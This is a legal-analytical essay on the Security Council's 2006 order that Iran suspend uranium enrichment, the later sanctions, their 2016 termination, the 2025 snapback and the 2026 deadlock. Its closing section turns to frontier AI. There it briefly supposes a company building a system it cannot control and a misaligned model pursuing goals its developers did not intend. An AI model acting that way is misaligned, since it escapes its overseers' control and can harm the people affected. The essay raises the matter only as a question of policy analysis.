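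### Whether provisional measures bind

Article 40 lets the Council "call upon" the parties to comply with provisional measures, a phrase diplomats normally use for requests. Article 39 mentions measures under Articles 41 and 42 but not Article 40. On the text alone, a state could argue that it may decline a provisional measure and accept the political consequences.

In *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, Wood and Sthoeger collect the arguments against reading Article 40 as producing only recommendations. The International Court of Justice has indicated that "calls upon" can introduce a binding decision, and in 1966 the Council used the phrase to authorise force. Some writers add that Article 40 would otherwise be redundant, because the Council can already make recommendations under Chapter VI. The judges in *Tadić* declined to take a position.

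The Council's practice is clearer than the text. In August 1947 it called on the parties in Indonesia to stop fighting and settle their dispute peacefully. Australia's draft had named Articles 39 and 40, but the adopted resolution did not. The United States then said that the Council had acted under Article 40 and that the parties were therefore bound. Belgium and others denied that the Council had used Article 40. Wood and Sthoeger think these members implicitly accepted that a measure under Article 40 would bind. This is an inference from what the members did not say, so the Indonesian case alone is weak evidence that such measures bind.

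Palestine in 1948 is a much stronger case. In July the Council "ordered" a ceasefire under Article 40 and gave the parties 24 hours to stop fighting in Jerusalem. In October it reminded them of their obligations, and in November it required them, "as a further provisional measure", to negotiate an armistice.

In 1987 the Council cited Article 40 when it demanded that Iran and Iraq cease fire and withdraw. Several members described the demand as a legal obligation, and Iraq accepted that it was bound. Iran refused to accept the resolution because it considered the text biased, an objection that does not dispute that Article 40 can bind. The Council used the article again in August 1990 to demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, and France, Canada and China were among the members that treated that demand as binding.

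By 2006, it was hard to argue that Article 40 allowed the Council only to make requests. But in all four precedents, the Council was telling armies in the field to stop fighting or withdraw. Those precedents are weaker support for making a country at peace shut down part of an industry.

### The wording of the July demand

Resolution 1696, which appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), "calls upon" Iran to take the steps the IAEA Board had listed in February, to act in accordance with the Additional Protocol and to give inspectors the transparency they requested. The Council uses a stronger verb only in paragraph 2, where it "demands" that Iran "shall suspend" all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development, with the IAEA verifying the suspension.

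The last clause of the preamble gives the purpose as "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". It is doubtful that the Board had required a suspension, but the Council could create a duty to suspend even if none already existed.

The suspension was still a demand, not a request, although Spies and Burroughs saw the absence of "decides" as a softening of tone. According to the UN Security Council record of the meeting, the British, French and Russian representatives all called the suspension mandatory. China's representative, whose government had resisted stronger wording, reminded Iran that Article 25 of the Charter obliges members to carry out Council resolutions. Even Coffey (2016), who considers the order invalid, accepts that the Council meant it to bind. In *Let’s Get Into the Legalities*, a doctoral thesis on Iran's legal position, Coffey reasons that the Council would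 have written "calls upon" or "urges" if it had wanted only to recommend.

The Council's stated complaint was mostly about unanswered questions, but because of its choice of verbs, the one step it clearly required of Iran would not answer them. Stopping the centrifuges at Natanz does not explain where a particle of enriched uranium came from or what engineers did with a set of drawings. Extra cooperation with inspectors would have helped more, but for the time being the Council only asked for it.

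### Preventing aggravation

Whether a suspension could prevent an aggravation of the situation depends on how one defines the situation. A halt was an obvious remedy if the situation was the growth of Iran's enrichment programme, since the Council had noted that Iran was expanding the work and its engineers learned more with every month of research. But a binding order could easily worsen the quarrel between Iran and other governments, if that was the situation.

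Qatar's representative, who described his country as no more than 200 kilometres from Iran's reactors, said the resolution would "only intensify the conflagration in our region", where Israel was then at war in Lebanon. Zarif told the Council that its involvement "hinders rather than helps". He had evidence for this, because Iran had cooperated more extensively with inspectors before the Board brought in the Council. Iran's foreign ministry had also warned that Iran would drop the six governments' June offer from its agenda if the Council adopted any resolution. Spies and Burroughs predicted that the offer would be the first casualty of the vote.

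The timing strengthened the objection, because Iran had promised to answer the offer by 22 August, three weeks after the vote. JURIST's *The Security Council on Iran* (2006), a legal commentary, called the decision to act before then "puzzling" and suggested that some members might prefer confrontation to compromise. Zarif complained that the Europeans had taken nearly five months to consider an Iranian proposal in 2005 but now would not wait three weeks for Iran's answer. Tanzania voted for the resolution but regretted that the Council had not accommodated Iran's date.

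DefenceTalk reports that Churkin, answering for the sponsors the day before the vote, said the Council had set the deadline at 31 August to meet Iran's request for time. The dates support him, since Iran could reply on 22 August and still have nine days before the Council considered sanctions. But the offer already required Iran to suspend enrichment before talks could begin, and the resolution made this precondition a legal duty while Iran was still considering its reply. The extra days therefore did not remove the pressure Zarif was complaining about.

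By December the dispute had clearly worsened. Iran had stepped up its sensitive work and offered to export the technology, as Jones Parry complained in the UN Security Council record. It is harder to show that the order caused this, because Iran had resumed enrichment research in January and was expanding it well before July.

The failure does not make the order unlawful, because Article 40 concerns what the Council is trying to prevent, and the Council itself judges which measures are "necessary or desirable". The objection is stronger as an argument that the order was unwise, since Iran had said in advance that it would not comply with a mandatory suspension and the Council had no particular reason to disbelieve it.

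Spies and Burroughs also questioned whether the Council was trying to calm the dispute. Its July demand did not cover the heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, although reactors of that design are better suited to making weapons-grade plutonium than the light-water type at Bushehr. Spies and Burroughs thought the Arak reactor was at least as dangerous as the enrichment programme, and found it suspect that the Council had left it out while targeting the one activity Iran had declared its red line.

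Omitting the reactor from the July demand was less serious than it looks, because the reactor was unfinished and the demand covered reprocessing, which Iran would have needed to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. The Board had also asked Iran in February to reconsider building the reactor, so doing that was among the steps the Council "called upon" Iran to take. After the vote, Bolton nevertheless told Iran to suspend construction, as if this were as firm a requirement as halting enrichment. Suspending construction became a firm requirement only in December, when France explained that the reactor could produce plutonium of military quality, which had been equally true in July.

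### Leaving rights unprejudiced

Coffey's main argument against the July order rests on Article 40, which says provisional measures must be without prejudice to the rights of the parties. In Coffey's view, Iran had a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and a compulsory halt prejudiced that right. The Council therefore could not order it under Article 40, and Iran did not have to obey.

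Article 103 gives a Charter obligation priority over a conflicting treaty only if the Charter obligation is valid. Coffey argues that the Charter's own text prevented a valid obligation from arising, and Reed's argument that Charter obligations override treaty rights does not resolve that objection.

A step taken without prejudice leaves the underlying claim undecided, so Iran could stop enriching and still maintain that it was entitled to enrich. The Council recalled the treaty right in the preamble. Argentina gave this as a reason for voting in favour, and Tanzania said the resolution "does not in any way seek to constrain that right".

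Coffey's reading would also leave Article 40 with very little use. A ceasefire stops a state from fighting even if it is lawfully defending itself, and a withdrawal can take troops off land their government claims. Wood and Sthoeger observe that practically any provisional measure arguably prejudices somebody, and that this was already evident in 1948.

Still, a right means little to a state that can't exercise it. A stopped programme loses time and staff, and it loses more the longer the halt lasts. A three-month suspension is clearly compatible with Iran's right to enrich, but after ten years that right would exist mainly on paper, and Coffey's objection would be close to the truth even if her reading of the clause is too strict.

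Coffey also objects, citing several scholars, that the Council may not impose the terms on which states settle a dispute. Churkin's statement to the Council answers this objection: he said the suspension was "not a goal in itself" and should only help to clear up the open questions. But as Zarif reminded the Council, the European governments had asked Iran in August 2005 for a binding commitment not to pursue fuel-cycle work. The interim measure therefore looked a lot like the final settlement those governments wanted, which gives Coffey's objection some support.

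Her other objection relies on Article 2(7) of the Charter, which keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The article makes an exception for enforcement measures, but the *Tadić* judges held that provisional measures are not enforcement, so Coffey concludes that Iran's decision to enrich was protected. This is the least convincing part of her case, because Iran had joined a treaty on the subject and accepted international inspection of all its nuclear material, which hardly left its enrichment programme a purely domestic matter.

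### Whether the July order was temporary

The *Tadić* judges described measures under Article 40 as a "holding operation" with a "cooling-off effect". Wood and Sthoeger understand them as immediate steps taken while the Council is still deliberating. Churkin similarly called the suspension "an interim measure during the period necessary for resolving the issue".

Resolution 1696 set no date or event that would end the suspension. The 31 August deadline was for Iran to comply and for the IAEA to report on whether it had. In paragraph 9, the Council confirmed that further measures would not be needed if Iran complied. The Council thereby protected Iran from sanctions if it obeyed, but did not specify when Iran could resume enrichment.

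The six governments' proposals, which were separate from the resolution, came closest to an answer. Jones Parry said they provided for a review of the halt "once international confidence in Iran's intentions has been restored". Iran had not accepted the proposals, and the review would begin only when other governments felt reassured. Spies and Burroughs described the proposals as an attempt to persuade Iran to suspend enrichment indefinitely.

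In the Palestine case in 1948, the Council ordered a ceasefire and four months later ordered both sides to negotiate an armistice, which gave them a binding route out of the temporary arrangement. In 2006, by contrast, only Iran had a duty. The Council "endorses" the June proposals in paragraph 4, but it did not oblige any government to negotiate with Iran if Iran stopped. The British, French, Russian and Chinese representatives offered to hold back from further Council action if Iran complied and entered talks. These were serious diplomatic assurances, but Iran could not have enforced them.

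### From a demand to sanctions

Iran let the deadline pass, and on 23 December the Council adopted resolution 1737, which differs from the July order in most important respects.

| Subject | Resolution 1696, July 2006 | Resolution 1737, December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter power | Article 40 | Article 41 |
| Verb for the suspension | "Demands" | "Decides" |
| Work that Iran must stop | Enrichment and reprocessing, including research | The same, plus all heavy-water projects |
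| The Board's other steps | The Council "calls upon" Iran to take them | The Council "affirms" that Iran "shall" take them |
| Access for inspectors | A request for transparency | A duty to give the access needed to verify the suspension and resolve outstanding issues |
| Additional Protocol | A request to act in accordance with it | A request to ratify it promptly |
| Duties of other states | A request to be vigilant about sensitive exports | Binding trade bans and asset freezes |

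The December resolution thus extended Iran's obligations to cover the Council's concerns. Iran now had to help resolve the outstanding issues as well as stop enriching, although the Council still only requested that it ratify the Additional Protocol.

The trade bans covered equipment and technology for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. States also had to block related training, finance and services, and Iran could not export the listed items. States had to freeze the foreign assets of the ten organisations and twelve people named in the annex, and report if any of the twelve entered their territory. The Council asked governments to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to the sensitive work. It set up a committee of all fifteen members to run the sanctions and consider exemptions.

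The Council took care not to restrict ordinary nuclear power. States could still supply light-water reactor equipment and low-enriched uranium in finished fuel assemblies, which exempted the reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA could continue to provide technical help for food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes.

In the preamble, the Council said the sanctions were meant to persuade Iran to comply and to "constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies". Persuasion depends on Iran's government changing its mind, but an embargo can slow a programme even without that, because the suppliers are in other countries. This gave the sanctions a practical advantage over the July order, which could achieve nothing unless Iran obeyed it.

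The move to Article 41 also changed the legal argument. Article 41 has no clause protecting the parties' rights from prejudice, and Wood and Sthoeger find nothing in the Charter that requires measures under it to be temporary. They add that the Council could have ordered the original measures under Article 41 even if Article 40 did not allow binding ones. Coffey tests the December suspension against Article 40, although the Council was no longer acting under it. Her objection therefore applies, at most, to the 145 days between the two resolutions and to the Council's reliance on Iran's disobedience in that period. The lack of a threat finding, however, mattered more under Article 41 than under Article 40.

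### Two ways out of the sanctions

In paragraph 24 the Council told Iran how it could get relief from the sanctions. France called the sanctions reversible because of this paragraph, and Russia and China cited its terms when they explained their votes.

Under paragraph 24(a), the Council would suspend the sanctions "if and for so long as" Iran suspended all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, as verified by the IAEA, to allow for negotiations. Iran did not have to answer any outstanding questions first. Inspectors could confirm that the known centrifuges had stopped, but not that Iran had no others. If talks failed and Iran restarted its centrifuges, the sanctions would resume.

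Under paragraph 24(b), the Council would end the sanctions permanently once it determined that Iran had "fully complied" with its obligations under the Council's resolutions and had met the Board's requirements, "as confirmed by the IAEA Board". Iran therefore needed a favourable judgment from the Board and then another from the Council. If Iran did not comply, paragraph 24(c) committed the Council to further measures under Article 41.

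None of the speakers mentioned a gap in these terms. Paragraph 24(b) lists the provisions that the Council would terminate, which cover trade, finance, travel and assets, but it does not include paragraph 2, the order to suspend. Iran could in principle have satisfied everyone and seen the sanctions lifted, but still had a legal duty not to enrich until the Council decided otherwise. The Council would probably have ended the suspension at the same time, but it had not promised to.

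Zarif told the Council that a suspension was only a stopgap to allow time for a real solution. To Iran's government, paragraph 24(a) looked like an invitation to repeat the earlier two-year halt and give up its main leverage.

### Why full compliance was hard to show

Full compliance included the steps the Board considered essential to building confidence. Iran could influence other governments' confidence, but completing those steps would not guarantee it.

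Some parts of the test were concrete, such as whether Iran had ratified the Additional Protocol and whether a plant was running, which inspectors could see. Other parts were open-ended. In July the Council asked for "all transparency measures as the IAEA may request". In December it required Iran to help resolve "all outstanding issues, as identified in IAEA reports", and the IAEA could add more in each new report. Honest cooperation might even have lengthened the list for a while, since inspectors who gain access to a workshop often leave with more questions.

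Another difficulty was that the Board consists of governments, and some of those whose doubts had led to the referral would help decide whether to confirm that Iran had complied. A government that still distrusted Iran could nearly always find some step incomplete, and could do so in good faith, because a country that hides things well would be expected to pass an inspection, just like one with nothing to hide.

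Such an open test is defensible. Iran had given inspectors false accounts before, and it could have completed every item on a fixed checklist while continuing whatever was not on it. An open test also let the Council be lenient, because no rule stated how much remaining doubt required the sanctions to continue. Members could decide they were satisfied whenever their politics allowed it.

Iran had an easier path under Russia's view of the July order. If the suspension existed to help the IAEA finish its investigation, it should have become unnecessary once the investigation was complete. Spies and Burroughs suggested that Iran could ratify the protocol, cooperate quickly, and go a long way towards restoring confidence "regardless of the status of its enrichment program". They also thought Iran would be wise to suspend enrichment during negotiations. But the resolution did not bind the other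 members to Russia's view, and both December exits required Iran to stop enriching.

### How the order ended

Iran never met the test in paragraph 24(b). The order ended because the governments concerned agreed on something else.

On 20 July 2015 all fifteen Council members voted for resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal (UN Security Council, 2015). The Council affirmed that the deal marked a "fundamental shift" in its consideration of the issue, according to the summary *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). It also affirmed that carrying out the deal in full "would contribute to building confidence" in the peaceful nature of Iran's programme.

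The new condition was much narrower than the old one. Paragraph 7 of the resolution provided that resolutions 1696, 1737 and five later ones would terminate when the UN Security Council received an IAEA report that Iran had taken certain actions specified in the deal. The IAEA delivered the report on 16 January 2016, and the Security Council official who oversaw the resolution's implementation recorded that all seven ended that day. Termination did not require a finding that Iran had fully complied with the earlier resolutions. Iran had not done so, since it had kept enriching uranium, and the deal allowed it to continue within limits.

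In paragraph 6 the Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it reached the "Broader Conclusion", the agency's term for a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. The Council had complained in 2006 that it lacked this basis for confidence, but it now allowed the old resolutions to end without it.

The Board changed its own requirements in the same way. IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board of Governors on 15 December 2015* (2015) terminated twelve earlier Board resolutions on the same trigger, including the September 2005 finding of non-compliance and the February 2006 list of steps required of Iran. The Board thus cancelled the requirements without confirming that Iran had met them, in the same month that the IAEA's final assessment left open several questions about past weapons work.

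This was not irregular, since a body that sets conditions can normally replace them, but it makes paragraph 24(b) a poor guide to what would end the sanctions. A government reading it in 2006 would have concluded that Iran had to stop enriching and satisfy the inspectors. Instead, Iran kept enriching and obtained relief by accepting limits that inspectors could check. The order had failed by the wording of the December resolution, but it had arguably worked by the standard of China's representative, who had told the Council that sanctions were a means of bringing Iran back to negotiations.

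The Council tried to stop other states from relying on this outcome by stating in resolution 2231 that the deal sets no precedent for them. It also decided that all of the resolution's provisions would terminate ten years after the deal's formal adoption. That would have closed the case in October 2025, but the old orders came back into force first.

### Whether nine years can be provisional

The order to suspend enrichment began as an interim measure, but it legally bound Iran continuously from 31 July 2006 to 16 January 2016, nearly nine and a half years.

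A lawyer defending the Council could say that only the first five months of the suspension count as provisional. The framers of the Charter expected Article 40 to stop being relevant once the Council had acted under Article 41, and from December 2006 the suspension had a second legal basis with no time limit. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the Council also left resolution 1696 in force and released Iran from it only through the deal.

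It is less persuasive as an account of what the members had told Iran and each other they were doing. They continued to use the word "suspension", and in December they again recalled Iran's treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy. Both imply that Iran would one day resume. Yet neither resolution had an expiry date or a point at which the sponsors had to make their case again, so the order stayed in force until the Council acted to end it. If the order had needed renewal, members would have had to vote on the suspension itself in light of new evidence, such as the 2007 American estimate that the weapons programme had stopped.

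The question is harder to settle because Iran never halted all enrichment during those years, and the other governments therefore never had to show what they would do in return. If Iran had stopped in August 2006, the suspension might have lasted a few months, until talks produced an agreement, or become permanent because some governments were never quite reassured.

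## Getting and keeping the permanent members' agreement

The Security Council could order Iran to suspend enrichment only if none of the five permanent members vetoed the order. Once it was adopted, any one of them could keep it in force by vetoing a resolution to end it. Russia and China let the order pass in 2006 in return for limits on what further action it could lead to. In September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council again, on grounds at least as strong as before, but by then Russia and China denied that the Council still had an Iranian nuclear case to consider.

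### What Russia and China got for their votes

Resolution 1696 passed by fourteen votes to one, with Qatar against. Speeches in the UN Security Council record show what the two most reluctant permanent members had obtained. Churkin, speaking for Russia, called the suspension an interim measure, which left Russia free to argue later that it should end. He also said it was "crucial" that any further measures should "rule out the use of military force", and that this followed unambiguously from the text. The text was less clear. The Council announced that it would act next under Article 41, which covers only measures short of force, but it did not forbid anyone to attack Iran. Tanzania nevertheless said it had voted in favour essentially because the resolution excluded force.

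The assurance covered only what the Council might authorise. Zarif quoted Bolton, who had told a pro-Israel lobby group that March that the United States was not relying on the Council "as the only tool in our toolbox". Russia could make it harder for a government to cite the resolution as permission for an attack, but could not stop a government that was willing to attack without permission.

Both governments also kept the IAEA central to the case. Churkin said the resolution's main goal was to support the agency's work, and Liu said the Council could not handle the issue "single-handedly". This helped them because the agency would report on whether Iran had complied, and Western intelligence assessments alone could not settle that question.

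The six governments' June offer also stayed open. According to Jones Parry, it included light-water reactors, legally binding assurances of fuel supply, a trade agreement with the European Union and a share in an enrichment plant in Russia. The plant would have given Russia a role in any settlement and presumably some business.

In exchange, the Western governments got a mandatory suspension and a written statement that the Council intended to adopt Article 41 measures if Iran refused. The statement was valuable because it committed Russia and China politically to sanctions before Iran had answered, and both countries voted for sanctions in December.

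Zarif objected that the sponsors were ignoring most of the world. He quoted the Organization of the Islamic Conference, whose 57 members wanted talks without preconditions, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which included most UN members. But neither group had a veto, and several non-aligned states on the Council voted for the resolution.

### How the old orders returned in 2025

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal designed snapback so that no single veto could protect Iran. Under resolution 2231, a party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The earlier sanctions resolutions would then take effect again after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that.

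France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. South Korea, as Council president, introduced a draft to continue the sanctions relief, but it failed on 19 September. A second attempt failed a week later, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

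Russia told the Council that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use snapback. Russia also called the three European governments "chronic violators", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, which suggests an argument that a party that breaches a deal cannot use the deal's remedies. Russia later said that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had therefore finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. China's representative said the Council had "never reached a consensus" on the use of snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

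China's point is the weakest of these, because snapback was meant to work without consensus. The expiry argument fails if the European notice was valid, because the old resolutions would then have returned three weeks before resolution 2231 ran out, and they had no expiry date of their own. The dispute therefore depends on whether the three governments were entitled to give notice, and neither side has to submit that question to a court.

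The Western governments weakened their case slightly when they told the IAEA Board that the Council "decided to reinstate" six resolutions (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The Council had failed to decide otherwise, which under resolution 2231 had the same legal effect as a decision to reinstate them but did not show that its members agreed.

### The Board's findings and the second report

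The Board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. The grounds resembled those of 2005. Inspectors had found uranium traces at several undeclared sites, and since 2019 Iran had given no "technically credible answers" about where the material came from or where it was now, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Western officials suspected the traces came from the weapons work that ended in 2003.

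The Board put off its report to the Council for fifteen months. In November 2025 it restored the director general's mandate to report on the revived Council resolutions, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. In June 2026 it passed another resolution on Iran, by 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and in September it requested the report, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Support grew with each vote, and Russia, China and Niger voted against all three times.

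The IAEA Board made no new finding of Iranian non-compliance in June 2026, although the Arms Control Association reported a second one. In paragraph 2 of that month's resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board only "recalls" that Iran's earlier failures constitute non-compliance. The sponsors described the resolution the same way in a September statement published by the UK government. Reuters also reported that the non-compliance finding predates the war and that access to the bombed sites is a separate dispute (Al-Monitor, 2026).

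The mistake is understandable because the Board did add new complaints in June. It regretted that Iran had not provided the information and access needed to verify its declared material. It also cited Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, which it had not done in 2005, and stated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion to weapons. Article 19 gave the Board a second possible basis for a report.

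The sponsors called the September resolution "technical and balanced" and said its only purpose was to fulfil a duty the Board had deferred. Russia, China and Iran replied in a joint statement that the decision to report "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the IAEA Statute, under which the Board "shall report" non-compliance. That duty does not depend on resolution 2231, so Russia and China could be right about snapback and still wrong about the report. Their objection about politicisation was stronger, because the Board had chosen when to perform a duty it called mandatory. But the Board had done the same in 2005, and Russia and China voted for the report that followed.

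### Sanctions that nobody can administer

The restored resolutions provide for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance. Neither has worked properly since snapback. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but the Council never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

In March 2026, Russia and China declared that the Council could not re-establish either body. According to an automatic transcript on UN Transcripts, Russia's representative said the two governments had blocked the Council's programme of work for that month because there were no grounds for a briefing by the committee. The representative said they had also opposed agreement on the committee's report. The dispute spread to other business. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month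 deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees in 2026.

Two votes show how much difference a veto makes. On 9 June, Russia forced a vote on whether the Council could meet about the committee. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. On 17 September, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. The votes were the same, but the proposal failed because the veto applies to substantive decisions.

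Russia and China did not need a veto to obstruct the committee. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the committee, unlike the panel, has no fixed term, so it still formally exists. But it needs a chair, and its reports require agreement.

Several governments looked for ways around the deadlock. Liberia suggested in June that the UN Secretariat temporarily take over the reporting. After the September veto, the United States said it would focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The AP described another possibility, a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one governments set up after a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024. Such a team could collect evidence,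 but Russia and China would have even less reason to accept its conclusions.

The Council took up the Board's report. On 27 October, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, urged Iran to give inspectors access "without any further delay", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The article described the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. News agencies had reported no new Council order or sanctions by early December.

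| | First report, February 2006 | Second report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding behind it | Non-compliance, over hidden enrichment and related work | Non-compliance, over unexplained uranium at undeclared sites |
| Enriched uranium | Very small amounts, below 5 per cent | 440.9 kg at 60 per cent by the agency's last estimate, unverified since June 2025 |
| Inspectors' access | Wide, until Iran cut it after the report | None to any declared facility since June 2026 |
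| Russia and China on the Board | In favour | Against |
| Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites | None | Strikes in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026 |
| Council's response | A binding order within six months, then sanctions | A meeting, with no new measure reported |

The evidence was more worrying in the second case than in 2006, so it cannot explain why the response was weaker. Uranium at 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

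### Whether attacks change the meaning of lost confidence

Iran replied that the inspectors had lost access because of the attacks. In June its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, complained that the Board was treating the situation "as if nothing had happened". He said the strikes had destroyed the "legal, technical, and operational foundations" for normal safeguards in Iran, Newsday reported. In September he called safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". By November he was arguing that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

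The timing partly supports him. The United States, a sponsor of the June 2026 resolution, launched air strikes on Iran early on the day the Board adopted it. In the week of the September vote, it destroyed five Iranian oil tankers. Article 19 requires the Board to give a state every reasonable opportunity to provide assurance, and it is fair to ask whether Iran had that opportunity while one of the sponsors was bombing it.

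The Western governments accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said the agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out and was ready to return at short notice. That answers only part of Najafi's argument, because a site with no radiation hazards could still be attacked.

The sponsors' better evidence concerned steps Iran could have taken without opening a damaged building. Iran had given the agency no information on the status of any of its declared nuclear facilities or material during the latest reporting period. It had not disclosed the precise location of its fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Najafi said in June that inspectors had been to "all unaffected facilities", but the sponsors replied that Iran had repeatedly delayed visits, and by September it was allowing none. Iran may have feared that anything it told the agency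 would help its enemies choose targets. That would explain why it withheld information, but would not show that cooperation was physically impossible.

President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. This could mean that Iran was withholding access as a bargaining chip, that an agreement would make inspections safe by ending the strikes, or both.

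In 2006 "lost confidence" meant mainly that other governments doubted Iran's honesty. After the attacks it also meant that inspectors did not know where the uranium was. Refusing access to a bombed plant is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a government with nothing to hide might refuse as well. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that a government wants nuclear weapons. Suppose also that it would refuse access after such attacks 95 per cent of the time if it did, and 80 per cent of the time if it did not. These numbers are only illustrative. The refusal then raises the chance of intent to

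(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23%

That is a small change compared with a rise to 43 per cent for concealment in peacetime on the earlier assumptions. But the missing uranium is equally dangerous whoever caused the inspectors to lose track of it. Someone could still enrich it further, which is a good reason to want it found quickly.

The Council could therefore still treat the loss of access as a security problem, but it should be slower to treat it as Iran's offence. A fair order would also have to address the attacks, since inspectors need them to stop. This objection does not apply to the June 2025 finding, because that finding concerned questions Iran had failed to answer for six years before the first strike.

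### Why the agreement did not last

The war is the most obvious explanation for the change in Russia's and China's position. In 2006 Russia valued the assurance that the Council's measures would exclude force. By 2026 the United States and Israel had used force without the Council, so a similar assurance would have been worth little. China's representative blamed the deadlock on the United States, which he said had undermined diplomacy.

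The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China were blocking the experts to hide their own prohibited cooperation with Iran. She was a party to the dispute, but the North Korean case gives her claim some support. Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024 although nobody had attacked that country, so the war on Iran cannot be the whole reason for Russia's hostility to sanctions monitoring. Relations among the permanent members had also worsened for reasons unrelated to Iran, and two referrals are too few to separate these causes.

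Sponsors still need the permanent members' agreement after the Council adopts a resolution. Snapback could restore the text of the old orders against the wishes of two permanent members, but it could not make them appoint experts, approve reports or enforce an embargo they considered void. Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report (2025) noted that a challenge to the committee and panel could complicate enforcement even if the measures stayed legally binding, and such a challenge did complicate it.

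Sponsors could try to protect an order by giving its monitoring body no expiry date either. That would have prevented the September veto, but not the dispute over the committee, which already has no expiry date. It would also give members one less occasion to reconsider the evidence, and the 2006 suspension already had too few. The limits that Russia and China obtained in 2006 probably did more to keep the sanctions working than any procedural measure, because they gave both governments a reason to support the result.

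### Whether a vote can be a legal standard

Al-Jbori (2026) argues in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* that if a threat to the peace is whatever the five permanent members can agree to call one, Article 39 works "less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome". On Gaza, he counts at least eight vetoes and four adopted resolutions since October 2023, none with a formal Article 39 determination. Russia, the state accused of aggression in Ukraine, has a veto itself. The Council also made no determination about the strikes that began the wider war with Iran in February 2026. Zarif had complained in 2006 that the Council was prevented from reacting even to threats of force against Iran.

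Al-Jbori overstates one example when he writes that the Council never agreed that the war in Syria met the Article 39 threshold. In resolution 2118 (2013), the Council determined that the use of chemical weapons there was a threat to international peace and security. His general point still holds, because that finding also needed the permanent members' agreement.

A legal standard can still constrain decisions made by vote. Appeal judges vote, but they must apply a legal test, give reasons and stand aside when they have an interest in the case. Under Chapter VII, the permanent members have no definition of a threat to the peace to apply, need not explain their votes and can vote on their own conduct. Both the Council's 2006 order and its silence in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of whether Iran's programme was a threat at the time.

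Al-Jbori does not want a rigid definition because he thinks governments would evade it. He suggests that permanent members voluntarily withhold their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, which France and Mexico have also promoted, but this would not apply to a dispute over enrichment. He also wants the General Assembly to act more often when the Council is deadlocked, though the Assembly can only recommend that a state suspend its nuclear work. His remaining proposal, clearer criteria for Article 39 findings, would have been more relevant in 2006, because the sponsors would have had more pressure to say what the threat from Iran was. But Russia and China accepted resolution 1696 only after the sponsors removed that statement, so such criteria might have left the Council with no order.

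## Whether doubts about frontier AI could count as a threat to the peace

Clearer criteria for Article 39 would have to specify whether a threat to the peace requires someone to be planning harm. In Iran's case, nearly everyone argued as if it does, but many people who worry about frontier AI don't accuse anyone of planning harm. They fear that a company will build a system in good faith and then find that it cannot control the system.

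### Doubts about honesty, intentions and behaviour

Doubt about honesty is doubt that a government or company has told the truth about its work. The IAEA had good reason to doubt Iran's honesty, because Iranian officials had given a false account of some missing uranium gas.

Doubt about intentions concerns how the government or company means to use the results. Iran could have used its enriched uranium in reactors or weapons. With AI, a government might want help developing biological weapons, or a company might plan to drop its own safety limits once they became expensive.

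Doubt about behaviour concerns what a system will do, regardless of what its makers intend. This doubt hardly arose with Iran, because enriched uranium does not act on its own. Qatar came closest to raising it in December 2006, when it cited the safety of Iran's nuclear facilities as its reason for supporting sanctions. Engineers train an AI model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what it will do. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

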